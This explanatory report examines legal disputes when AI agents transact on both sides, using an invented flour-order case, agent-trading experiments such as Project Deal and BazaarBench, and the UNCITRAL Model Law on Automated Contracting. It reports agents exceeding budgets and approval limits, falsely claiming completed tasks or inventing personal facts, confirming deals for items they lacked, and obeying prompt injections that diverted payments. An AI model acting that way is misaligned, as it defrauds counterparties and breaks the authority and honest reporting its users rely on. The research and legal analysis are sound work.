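# Resolving disputes when both sides of a transaction are AI agents

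## What is in dispute when both sides used AI agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as making offers or payments, without a person approving each one. It is not an "agent" in the legal sense, which means a person with power to bind someone else. Firms have begun to let AI agents negotiate purchases, and deals with an AI agent acting for each side could soon follow. When such a deal goes wrong, someone has to work out what the two programs did and who bears the loss. The law that applies is mostly ordinary contract law, which developed around dealings between people. The evidence is largely whatever the programs and the systems around them recorded.

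Take an invented order. A bakery chain uses an AI agent to buy flour, and a mill uses one to sell it. One morning the two agents exchange an order, an acceptance and a withdrawal of the order. Each firm keeps a log, meaning a time-ordered record of what its system received, decided and sent, and the logs do not match:

| Message | Bakery's log | Mill's log |
|---|---|---|
| Order | sent 10:00:00, 400 sacks at €21 (€8,400) | received 10:00:01, 4,000 sacks at €21 (€84,000) |
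| Withdrawal of the order | sent 10:02:10 | received 10:02:40 |
| Acceptance | received 10:02:20 | sent 10:02:15 |

The mill loads 4,000 sacks and the bakery turns the lorries away. The mill claims €84,000. The bakery answers that it ordered only a tenth as much, and had in any case withdrawn the order before the mill accepted.

### What happened, and who bears the loss

Srivastava (2026), in *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce*, describes a similar but larger dispute. A purchasing agent pays a supplier $500,000. Two days later the supplier calls the transaction unauthorized, the buyer insists that its agent stayed within its instructions, and each side has only its own log. Srivastava presents a shared record that nobody can alter unnoticed as the solution, but it would resolve only part of the dispute. Even a perfect record shows only which messages the agents exchanged and in what order,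 not who pays for a message that nobody wanted.

Suppose a perfect record of the flour order showed that the bakery told its agent to buy 400 sacks and the agent ordered 4,000. The bakery and the mill could still dispute who should pay. The mill will say that the bakery chose to trade through software and is responsible for what the software sent. The bakery will say that the mill should have queried an order ten times the usual size, or that the firm that supplied the agent should pay. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives a consumer example in which an agent books a family holiday within budget, but on the wrong weekend and with nonrefundable flights. The user's authorization covered every payment and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so there is a loss even though no one disputes the facts.

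A firm can also end up bearing a loss without anyone finding out what happened. The bakery and the mill might have agreed in advance that the mill's log is conclusive, or a court might find the evidence evenly balanced and decide against whichever firm had to prove the point. But a rule that each firm pays for its own agent's errors can't be applied until somebody shows whose agent erred. The American Arbitration Association, a large US provider of arbitration, proposes four questions for these disputes in *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*: who is behind an action, on whose behalf, what the parties agreed, and what authority the agent had. These are sensible questions, but they mostly concern the record and the agent's permissions, so a tribunal could answer all four and still have to decide who pays.

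### Who might have to pay

The bakery and the mill are the users, the firms the agents act for, and each is the other's counterparty. Each user may have a provider, the firm that built or supplied its agent. A platform may have introduced the two agents or carried their messages, in which case it holds a third log. A payment firm moves the money. Wagman gives a reason why the loss might fall on almost any of them: the user gave an ambiguous instruction, the provider's model misread it, the seller's agent extracted worse terms, the platform ranked the options, or the payment firm executed the transaction. Wagman writes that no rule currently determines who bears the loss.

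That is a little too strong for the flour order. Rules of attribution, which determine whose act an automated action counts as, will usually let the mill sue the bakery. Whether the bakery can pass the loss on is much less settled. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposed framework for tort claims (claims for wrongs outside contract), would examine what the agent was free to do. If its tools allowed it to agree to payment terms with no spending cap and no request for confirmation, the developer, the toolmaker or the firm that deployed it may be liable. Wagman would have the industry decide beforehand who bears the loss, for instance by assigning it to the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. The card networks did something similar when they moved certain counterfeit-fraud losses onto whichever party had not adopted chip cards. With the flour, though, a cap in the bakery's agent and an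 alarm in the mill's would both have been cheap, so that test alone does not determine who should bear the loss.

Firms can agree by contract on how to handle some disputes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists among the possible safeguards an agreement between the participating firms that names arbitrators, standards of evidence and a cancellation period for high-value deals. Such an agreement binds only the firms that joined it. For harm to outsiders, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points to the common law. It adds that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, has left open how contractual allocations interact with negligence and agency law when several AI agents are involved.

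### Offer, acceptance and proof

According to Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent*, many disputes are likely to depend on identity or authority (who acted and with what permission) before anyone considers whether a contract was formed. In the flour order, nobody denies that the two agents belonged to the two firms, so whether a contract was formed matters.

A contract of sale normally needs an offer and an acceptance that matches it. If the bakery's order was for 400 sacks and the mill's agent replied "accepted, 4,000 sacks", the reply was a new offer, which the bakery never accepted. Until acceptance, most legal systems let the party that made an offer withdraw it, though German law holds it to the offer for a reasonable time unless the offer excludes this. Under the UN sales convention of 1980, which governs many cross-border sales between businesses, a withdrawal at this stage (called "revocation"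 in the convention) counts only if it reaches the seller before the seller has sent its acceptance. The bakery's case is therefore weaker than it looks, because both events took place at the mill's end and the bakery's log can show when the withdrawal left but not when it arrived.

A message means what a reasonable recipient would take it to mean, whatever the sender privately intended. Lawyers call this the objective theory, and its standard American illustration is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, which held a man to the sale of his farm although he swore he had been joking. Under this theory, an agent's order for 4,000 sacks is an order for 4,000 sacks even if the bakery wanted 400, subject to doctrines that protect a party whose mistake the other side knew about. The contracts scholar David Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, agrees only in part that the theory can be applied to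 AI agents without asking what anyone was thinking. Even in *Lucy*, the court cared whether the buyer actually believed the offer was serious. When the wording is ambiguous, courts often ask what the parties understood at the time, and may question the person who drafted the clause.

If the evidence doesn't settle a fact, the party with the burden of proof loses on that fact. The burden ordinarily falls on the party that asserts the fact. In English and American civil cases, that party must show that the fact is more likely true than not. German courts set a higher standard and require that the judge be convinced. The burden applies to each fact separately, so the mill has to prove that the order was for 4,000 sacks, and the bakery has to prove that its withdrawal arrived in time. If a court finds the two logs equally credible and has no other evidence, both firms fail to prove the point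 they needed, and the court can find at most a sale of 400 sacks for €8,400.

### How two logs come to disagree

Neither firm has to be lying. The withdrawal may have been delayed or lost. According to the two logs, it took thirty seconds to arrive, while the order took one. It may have sat in a queue on the mill's server while the mill's agent was composing its acceptance. In that case, the parties will argue over whether a message reaches a firm when it enters the firm's system or when the agent processes it. If the withdrawal had never arrived, the bakery's log would contain it, the mill's log would not, and both would be accurate. An agent can also miss a change made by its own firm. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer who cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked the limit only once, at the start, and closes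 the deal above the new one.

The order of events can also be disputed because each side's times come from its own clock. The table puts the bakery's withdrawal at 10:02:10 and the mill's acceptance at 10:02:15. If the bakery's clock ran ten seconds slow, the withdrawal really left at 10:02:20 and cannot have reached the mill before the mill accepted. Srivastava, citing 1978 work by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, points out that nobody can put the events of two platforms in order without trusting at least one platform's timestamps. Some events can be ordered without clocks, because a message must leave before it arrives and each log keeps its own sequence, but that does not help here. The bakery sent its withdrawal before it received the acceptance, and the mill sent its acceptance before it received the withdrawal. Both statements are true if the messages crossed, whichever was sent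 first. Srivastava proposes grouping events into batches, by default every sixty seconds, and sorting the events of one transaction within a batch by their reported times. Two messages five seconds apart would most likely share a batch, so their order would still depend on the two clocks.

Both sides may also receive the same message intact but read it differently. Suppose the order contained a field, "quantity: 400". The bakery counts in sacks and the mill's catalogue uses bundles of ten, so each agent converts the figure into sacks and logs a different number. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples of fields that can have different meanings in each firm, and note that the failure can go unnoticed because each agent acts on its own reading. The classic case is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, a nineteenth-century English dispute over cotton due on a ship called *Peerless*,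 when two ships of that name were making the voyage. Hoffman worries that such misunderstandings, once rare, could become common between agents that have no past dealings or shared trade usage to settle the meaning. Without such evidence, a court may read the term against the party that drafted it, fall back on the burden of proof, or hold that there was never a contract. The flour order is easier to resolve, because the mill can reach €84,000 only by reading the quantity in bundles and the price in sacks, which is a strained way to read one line of an order.

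An agent may also give a false account of its own acts. Suppose the withdrawal failed to send, but the bakery's agent wrote "withdrawal sent" in its summary of the morning. Reid and colleagues mention an agent that claims to have completed a job it did not finish. *Acting with AI* would make the interaction log the main evidence in court, including both the agent's calls to outside tools and its intermediate reasoning. The tool calls deserve more trust than the reasoning. Hoffman separates a record of what an agent received, was allowed to do and did from a record of why it did it, and doubts that the second exists for most current models. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, when planted hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, the model acknowledged them only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, but Hoffman also gives a reason for doubt that does not depend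 on it. An agent that has to explain last month's deal composes a new explanation, and may compose a different one tomorrow. Hoffman drafts a contract clause that would keep such explanations out of evidence. It makes an exception for logs that help establish which record of the order is genuine, and the dispute between the bakery and the mill would fall under that exception.

Last, somebody may have changed a log afterwards. If flour prices fell that week, a mill with 3,600 unwanted sacks has a motive to add a zero to the quantity ordered, and the bakery has one to insert a withdrawal. Srivastava warns that whoever controls an ordinary log can delete, alter or add entries without detection. The usual defence is to use hash chains and digital signatures, which make later changes visible.

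Even accurate, unaltered logs can be hard to match across companies. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) notes that a retailer may recognise an agent's provider without knowing which agent placed the order, while the payment service lists the same customer under another label. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. In Luitel's reading, the bill would not expressly require that these records can be linked across companies.

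### How far this trade has gone

Some markets have long had automated trading on both sides. Advertisers' and publishers' programs bid against each other in auctions that clear in milliseconds, though Reid and colleagues, writing in August 2026, found no agents built on language models there yet. In purchasing, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* reported in July 2026 that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts at scale. Usually only one side has an agent. Reid and colleagues describe agents from the firm Pactum that negotiate with Walmart's human suppliers within set limits. They call agents on both sides a near-term extension.

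Agents of different firms can already find and call each other through a protocol called Agent2Agent, which more than 150 organisations support, according to *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026). But the same paper describes handing over both procurement and sales to agents as something firms "may next" do. Consumers are no further along. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, lets agents pay merchants, but a person approves every purchase. As late as 4 December, *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) placed its scenario of a personal assistant haggling with three car dealers' agents in the near future. Outside experiments such as Project Deal, the clearest claim to a completed deal comes from two companies, ClawBank and Shodai. They say two AI agents negotiated, signed and carried out a contract written both as legal prose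 and as executable code, according to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian*. This looks more like a demonstration than a sign of regular commerce.

Wider use of AI agents would probably bring disputes quickly. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated and then performed simulated catering contracts, and they broke agreements with cooperative counterparties in 16 to 90 percent of episodes. A simulation has no lawyers or lost customers to discourage breaches, so the real rate may well be lower.

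No court appears to have decided a dispute in which AI agents built on language models acted for both sides. In April 2026 the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* described such cases as still to come, and in July the London barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court noted that few cases of any kind on liability for AI had reached the courts. The nearest American litigation is about an agent's access to a platform. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's Comet application had entered Amazon's protected systems without authorization. A federal court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and by July the case was before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case will help settle whether a platform can block an agent that a user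 wants to use there, but not whether two agents made a contract or on what terms. The first judge to face that question will probably start from the law of human agents, as *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) predicts.

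## Experiments in which AI agents trade with each other

No case about a deal between AI agents has been decided, so the best evidence of how such deals go wrong comes from experiments. Most simulate both the users and the goods. The main exception is *Project Deal* (2026), in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let agents trade its employees' belongings, which the employees then handed over.

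### How Project Deal worked

Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100, paid afterwards as a gift card, plus or minus whatever the person's agent had earned or spent. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers shaped the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. Once trading began, participants could not intervene, and the agents closed deals without asking them. Anthropic says it does not think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

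The market ran for a week on Slack, the company's messaging platform. Software called on the agents at random, and on its turn an agent could list an item, bid for someone else's or close a deal. Two agents reached agreement in ordinary language, then drew up the deal and confirmed it. The bargaining could be imprecise. In one exchange Anthropic published, the buyer's agent asks whether the $10 price of a spray-painted jack-o'-lantern is flexible. The seller's agent replies that the piece is the buyer's if the buyer is ready to shake on it, and a deal identifier with the date and both users' names follows. These messages don't show whether the agreed price was $10 or less, so a court would also need the confirmed deal.

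Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each user had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and users learned which one after completing a survey. In that market, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

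### Stronger and weaker agents

In the mixed markets, users with the stronger model, Opus, completed about two more deals each than users with Haiku. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Users who asked their agents to bargain hard got no statistically significant advantage once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices they had set.

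The users with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, users rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. By then they had seen the results of all four markets, which is more than a real customer would have to compare. The sample is small, but it suggests that complaints will be a poor measure of how often a weak agent costs its user money. A user who did notice would have little basis to sue, because courts rarely undo a contract just for a poor price.

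### Misread wishes and invented facts

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had only a short interview to work from, and he could not correct it during the week. Anthropic presents the purchase as a curiosity, with a photograph of him and the duplicate, and mentions no refund. In a commercial deal he would probably have had no claim against the seller, whose agent could not have known that he already owned the same snowboard. Any complaint would be against the provider of his own agent.

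Another user offered a free day with her dog. The agent that answered apologised for its slow reply and falsely claimed that it had been moving into a new place, where it now had "a whole conversation-starting chair situation". Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The two users went ahead with the dog day, and the invention did no harm because the arrangement didn't depend on where anyone lived. An invented claim about the age of a bike would be more serious. In law, a false statement of fact that leads someone to enter a contract is a misrepresentation, and it often lets the misled party cancel.

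Agents are likely to misread their users' wishes often. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up across six offices, each participant brought a book to give away and told Claude in a five-minute chat what they liked to read. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents had too little information about their users, and much less because of how they traded.

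### Disputes about authority

An authority dispute arises when an agent does something that its user did not permit. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in simple price bargaining. They paired nine models as buyers and sellers of 50 real products in electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and was told not to sell below it. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, ranging from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the wholesale cost.

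Buyers' agents exceeded their budgets at rates between 0.36 and 11.76 percent, depending on the model, and sellers' agents sold below cost at rates between 0.31 and 7.91 percent. Buyers' agents overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price. At the lowest budget, no deal could respect both sides' limits, so the right choice was to walk away. The overall rates therefore depend partly on how often the researchers set budgets that low. The models are also old now, and the weakest produced the worst rates. The seller's agent could not see the buyer's budget, as would also be the case in real trade, so it could not tell an over-budget acceptance from any other. Whether such an acceptance would bind the buyer depends on the rules of attribution.

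Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested more complicated permissions on 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A simulated user set one price that the agent could accept alone and a worse one that it must never go beyond. For any price between the two, the agent had to ask the user first. Depending on the model, agents agreed to a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23 percent of negotiations. In 48 percent of all agreements reached, the agent breached at least one duty to the user, including duties not to reveal private facts or the user's limit. In three scenarios out of ten, the user tightened the limit partway through, much like the buyer that Reid and colleagues imagine. To resolve a dispute over such a change, a tribunal would need to know what the instructions were when the agent accepted the deal, and the counterparty will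 not normally have that record.

The counterparty in Liu's experiment followed a fixed script. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TERMS-Bench* that when two language models bargain, either may be responsible for a bad outcome. Researchers use a known script so that they can trace a bad outcome to the agent under test. A tribunal facing two real agents would have no such script. It also could not infer much from the fact that a deal closed, because the strongest models Zhang and colleagues tested nearly always reached agreement where one was possible, but differed in the prices they got and in how well they kept to the rules.

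### Disputes about fairness

In other failures, the agent stays within its permissions but still gets its user a bad deal. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, four of the nine models sometimes paid more than the list price when the budget allowed it. Typically, the seller's agent asked early how much the buyer could spend, and the buyer's agent told it despite an instruction not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The seller's agent then moved its price towards that figure. Generous budgets also made agents settle sooner and win smaller discounts. When a weak model sold to a strong one, the seller took up to 14 percent less than when both models were strong. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more.

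Agents may also fail to shop around. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which agents for 100 invented customers ordered from agents for 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive proposals and pay. Across models and markets, it chose the first proposal to arrive 60 to 100 percent of the time, and rarely chose the third. This does customers no harm if the proposals are equally good, but it rewards businesses for answering fast rather than offering a better price. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

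Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as a restaurant award or a warning of food poisoning nearby. Some descriptions contained a prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, injections often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. In Liu's tests, the models followed an injected instruction in 5 to 57 percent of the negotiations that contained one.

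The law treats these cases differently. In most legal systems, a seller does nothing wrong by asking for the buyer's budget and getting an answer, or by replying first. A business that invents an award has made a misrepresentation. A prompt injection also raises a question of authority, because the agent has followed the counterparty's instructions instead of its user's. The law is less clear on how hard an agent may press a weaker one. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it sends its own agents into such bargaining.

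### Disputes about the record

A record can also be wrong when both agents agree on it. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market of 100 agents for 30 days. The market was then copied, and in each copy one of five models took over 20 of the agents for another week. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. The sellers under test committed to 916 deals. In 141 of these (15.4 percent), both agents confirmed that the deal was complete although the seller did not have the item available or had overstated its condition.

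All five models sometimes promised one item to several buyers. A seller running on GPT-5.5 promised its only tablet to two people. Each conversation would look normal on its own, but the researchers caught the problem because their simulator tracked ownership separately from the agents' messages. When they added sales targets and deadlines, attempts to promise an item twice rose from 71 to 107. The simulated platform did not reserve an item once the seller had accepted an offer. Doing so would prevent many of these cases. If an item was promised twice, a buyer who received nothing would have to contradict a confirmation that their own agent had sent.

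Whether the parties agreed can be just as uncertain. Zhu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to classify each reply from the buyer's agent as accepting, refusing or continuing to bargain. Every deal they counted therefore depended on one model's classification, and another reader might have placed the acceptance a message earlier or found none. Magentic Marketplace leaves little doubt about acceptance, because a customer's agent accepts by sending a payment that identifies a numbered proposal with its items and prices.

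### When the other side is hostile

Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial. The users were colleagues spending the company's money, and they had to meet in person to swap the goods. One organisation also governed every agent in the market, which is the easiest of three situations that Reid and colleagues distinguish. They expect new failures when agents belong to organisations that share rules but have conflicting incentives, and still more on the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents.

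Wang and colleagues came closer to hostile trade by telling the agents under test, in some runs, to extract money from others, for instance by listing goods they did not own. Under these instructions, the share of deals confirmed despite a missing or overstated item rose from 15.4 to 33.4 percent. The increase varied widely by model, from 13.9 to 55.5 percent for GPT-5.4 but only from 13.1 to 16.2 percent for GPT-5.5. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from items the sellers had never held. The researchers also recalculated the results assuming that any buyer who inspected an item would discover the problem and refuse it. Earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under hostile ones, so cheating barely raised them. The 14 bad deals that remained under hostile instructions all involved shipped goods, which the buyer could not inspect before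 confirming.

Losses in tests between two models may also be low because the opposing model is lenient. Liu notes that language models often fail to exploit an agent's disclosure of its user's limit. Liu's scripted counterparty instead offers exactly that limit as soon as the agent reveals it, and then refuses to move. A carefully programmed negotiator won 70 percent of the available gain on average against this counterparty, but won nothing once Liu added a single sentence disclosing the limit. People can also be less lenient than models. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked a shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock.

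In all the experiments between agents, the organisers held the record, in a Slack channel or a simulator's database. The flour dispute could not have arisen there, because the two sides did not keep separate logs, so the losing party had none to withhold or alter.

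## Who is bound: the UN Model Law on Automated Contracting and terms built on it

If a buyer's agent accepts a price above its budget, the user can argue that the acceptance was not their own act, or concede that it was and argue that enforcing the deal would be unfair. Since the 1990s, lawmakers have nearly always rejected the first argument, treating whatever an automated system does as the act of whoever uses it. They have been less sure about the second. The newest international text on the subject, the UN's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, contains an answer to the second argument, but states can leave it out.

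### The older statutes

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws that states can adopt or adapt as their own legislation. It wrote its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce for computers that exchanged orders in fixed formats. Under Article 13, a message counts as the sender's if it came from the sender, from someone with authority to act for the sender, or from a system the sender had programmed to run automatically. If the two sides agreed on a procedure for checking where messages come from, and the recipient applied it properly, the recipient may treat a message as the sender's even if an impostor sent it. The recipient may also assume that the message arrived as the sender meant it, unless it knew or should have known of an error in transmission. If the bakery's order left as 400 sacks and reached the mill as 4,000, the bakery would bear the error unless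 the mill should have noticed it.

More than 90 states have enacted the 1996 law, but not many adopted the paragraphs that shift risk. In a note on merging its electronic commerce texts, UNCITRAL (2026) suggests this is because those paragraphs go beyond linking a message to a person and also decide who bears a loss, which states usually leave to their general contract law.

In the United States, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. The official comments call an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it. The drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

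Section 10 of the same act covers errors and changes in transmission. If the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. The bakery and the mill might have agreed that each would read back the quantity of every order before acting on it. Under a second rule, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program can cancel if the program gave no chance to correct it, provided they report the mistake promptly and keep no benefit from the deal. This rule doesn't help the user of an AI agent that orders too much, because no individual made the error. The law of mistake and the parties' own contract govern everything else, so section 10 does very little for two firms that agreed on nothing beforehand.

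### Article 5: contracts that nobody reviewed

UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to states that December. The Model Law defines an "automated system" as a computer system that can act without a person necessarily reviewing or intervening. The definition includes systems that may produce different outputs from the same input. It therefore covers AI agents, although the Model Law's ten articles never use the term "artificial intelligence".

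Under Article 5, nobody can deny that a contract is valid or enforceable "on the sole ground" that no person reviewed or intervened in the steps that formed it. The same applies to each separate action, such as an offer, an acceptance or a notice of termination. An optional paragraph extends the rule to contracts that automated systems carry out. In the flour dispute, neither firm could avoid the contract merely by showing that no employee had read the messages.

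The words "sole ground" allow a party to object on any other ground. If the bakery and the mill had a framework contract under which a manager must approve any order above €50,000, the €84,000 order could fail because no manager approved it. UNCITRAL's official guide to the law (2025) gives a contractual requirement of human involvement as an example of such a ground. Under Article 10, a firm also can't excuse a breach on the ground that its software caused it.

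### Article 7: whose act it was

Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, whether in a framework contract or by accepting a platform's rules, that procedure applies. The bakery and the mill could agree, for instance, that every order signed with the bakery's digital key counts as the bakery's. Without such an agreement, an automated action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution, so the user whose agent exceeded its budget can't deny that the acceptance was the user's own act.

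Identifying who "uses" a system is harder when a marketplace hosts the agents for both sides. UNCITRAL looks for the person who, judged objectively, has the strongest link to the action. A court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited from the action, what kind of contract it was and how the parties usually dealt with each other. The user need not have known what the system was doing at each step. If the bakery and the mill both traded through agents hosted by one marketplace, the order would most likely still be attributed to the bakery and the acceptance to the mill.

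Article 7 is much less useful when the two sides' logs conflict. UNCITRAL explains that it links an output to a person rather than to the machine, and is not concerned with verifying that a message really came from a particular person's system. The bakery is responsible for whatever its agent sent, but if one log records 400 sacks and the other 4,000, Article 7 does not help a court find out which number the agent sent. It also does not settle who pays. UNCITRAL describes attribution as ordinarily a preliminary step, after which a court applies liability rules from other law.

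### Article 8: unexpected actions

UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a firm bears the risk of what its automated system does. Article 8 makes an exception. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the counterparty may not rely on an action if two conditions are both met:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the counterparty knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

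For the first condition, a court asks what the user could reasonably have expected at the time, not what it actually expected. The court considers the type of contract, past dealings and perhaps what the user had been told about the system. During the drafting, delegates described an unexpected action as one the user would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, had it known beforehand. The article covers unexpected actions by a system that works as designed, as well as those caused by programming errors, transmission errors or interference by third parties.

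Because of the second condition, Article 8 would not help most users whose agents overspend. A seller that cannot see the buyer's budget, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, has no reason to suspect that the buyer didn't want the deal. But a business that hides instructions to the customer's agent in its product description knows that the customer did not expect to buy on those instructions, so Article 8 would stop it from relying on the purchase.

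Between these extremes, a court has to decide what a firm "knew" when only its software handled the deal. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind, and one suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the firm put it into operation. UNCITRAL dropped the idea and left the matter to judges. The Singapore courts had already faced it in *Quoine v B2C2*, under the doctrine of unilateral mistake. Article 8 makes the problem easier because it doesn't require actual knowledge, so a court can ask what a reasonable person in the counterparty's situation would have known.

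That still leaves open what counts as the same situation. A sales clerk would probably query an order for ten times the usual quantity, but a program that accepts every order it has the stock to fill would not. If courts compare the mill with one that employs a clerk, firms that automate their sales will need alarms for odd orders. If they compare it with other automated mills, and few of those have alarms, Article 8 will rarely help anyone. No court has yet had to choose between these readings, but the first seems better because the Model Law is meant to keep a contract's legal treatment from depending on whether people or machines made it.

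Article 8 does not allocate the burden of proof either. Under the ordinary rule, the bakery would have to prove both conditions because it is the one that wants to escape. It can use its own records to prove what it told its agent. To prove what the mill should have known, it may need the mill's records, such as the order history that the mill's agent could consult or an unread warning from the mill's software. Article 9 leaves duties to disclose such information to other law. UNCITRAL says those duties might cover operation logs, but acknowledges that the parties may have no access to the logs when an outside provider runs the system.

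### The 4,000-sack order under Articles 7 and 8

Now suppose the two logs match. The bakery told its agent to buy 400 sacks, the agent ordered 4,000 at €21, and the mill's agent accepted. For two years the bakery has bought 350 to 450 sacks a week, always from this mill. The firms have no framework contract, and their country has enacted the whole Model Law.

The contract is not invalid merely because no person read it. The firms agreed on no procedure, so the order counts as the bakery's under the fallback rule in Article 7. The bakery then turns to Article 8 and would probably win. It shows that it told its agent to order 400 and that the agent had placed about a hundred orders without a similar error. The mill might answer that the provider's manual warned of mistakes with units, which would make the error easier to expect. If the bakery overcomes that argument, the order history is good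 evidence on the second condition, because the mill had two years of orders and this one was about ten times as large.

If this had been the bakery's first order, the mill would have had no earlier orders to compare it with, and mills regularly sell 4,000 sacks to large customers. The second condition would fail, and the bakery would be in breach for turning the lorries away. If the price had fallen to €18 by the time the mill resold the flour, the mill would have lost €3 on each of 4,000 sacks, or €12,000, plus the wasted haulage. The bakery would bear that loss if this were its first order, and the mill would bear it in the original case, although the bakery's agent made the same error in both.

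The bakery did want 400 sacks, but Article 8 doesn't provide for correcting the order to that amount. UNCITRAL explains that the article can defeat a claim that a contract exists or that it includes a particular term. If the court removes only the quantity, the order no longer states an amount, so there may be no sale at all unless another rule of contract law allows the court to write in 400.

### An optional article in a law not yet enacted

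A state can enact the Model Law without Article 8. UNCITRAL (2024) adopted the text with the whole article in square brackets and a footnote explaining that it is for states that want a specific provision on unexpected actions. Some delegates thought that existing law could already deal with such cases and that a separate rule might interfere with it. In a state that leaves out Article 8, the bakery would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

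The choice has had no practical effect so far, because no state appears to have enacted the Model Law by the end of 2025. The table of enactments that UNCITRAL (2025) issued in May had no column for it, and the enactments in UNCITRAL's annual report for 2025 (UNCITRAL, 2026) all belong to three older model laws, on electronic commerce, electronic transferable records and cross-border insolvency. States can be slow to adopt these texts. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that all Canadian jurisdictions have had a version of the 1996 electronic commerce law since the early 2000s, but Canada has adopted none of the later ones. The Commonwealth text it describes, a single statute meant to help member states adopt the newer model laws together, could speed up adoption.

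According to eTrade for all, UNCITRAL has also decided on further work in several areas, including automated contracting and a merger of its electronic commerce texts. The draft merged text reproduces the rules of Articles 7 and 8. It omits the brackets around the rule on unexpected actions, although UNCITRAL still describes that rule as optional in the accompanying note. In the same note, UNCITRAL raises the possibility of using the attribution rule outside contracts.

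### The European Law Institute's draft terms

Two firms that don't want to wait for legislation can write similar rules into their own contract. The European Law Institute, an association that drafts model rules for European private law, is preparing terms for this purpose with UNCITRAL. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is the current draft, version 7, dated 28 May 2026, and the institute's governing bodies have not approved it. Firms could put the terms in a framework contract that governs all their later automated deals, or a platform could impose them on its users.

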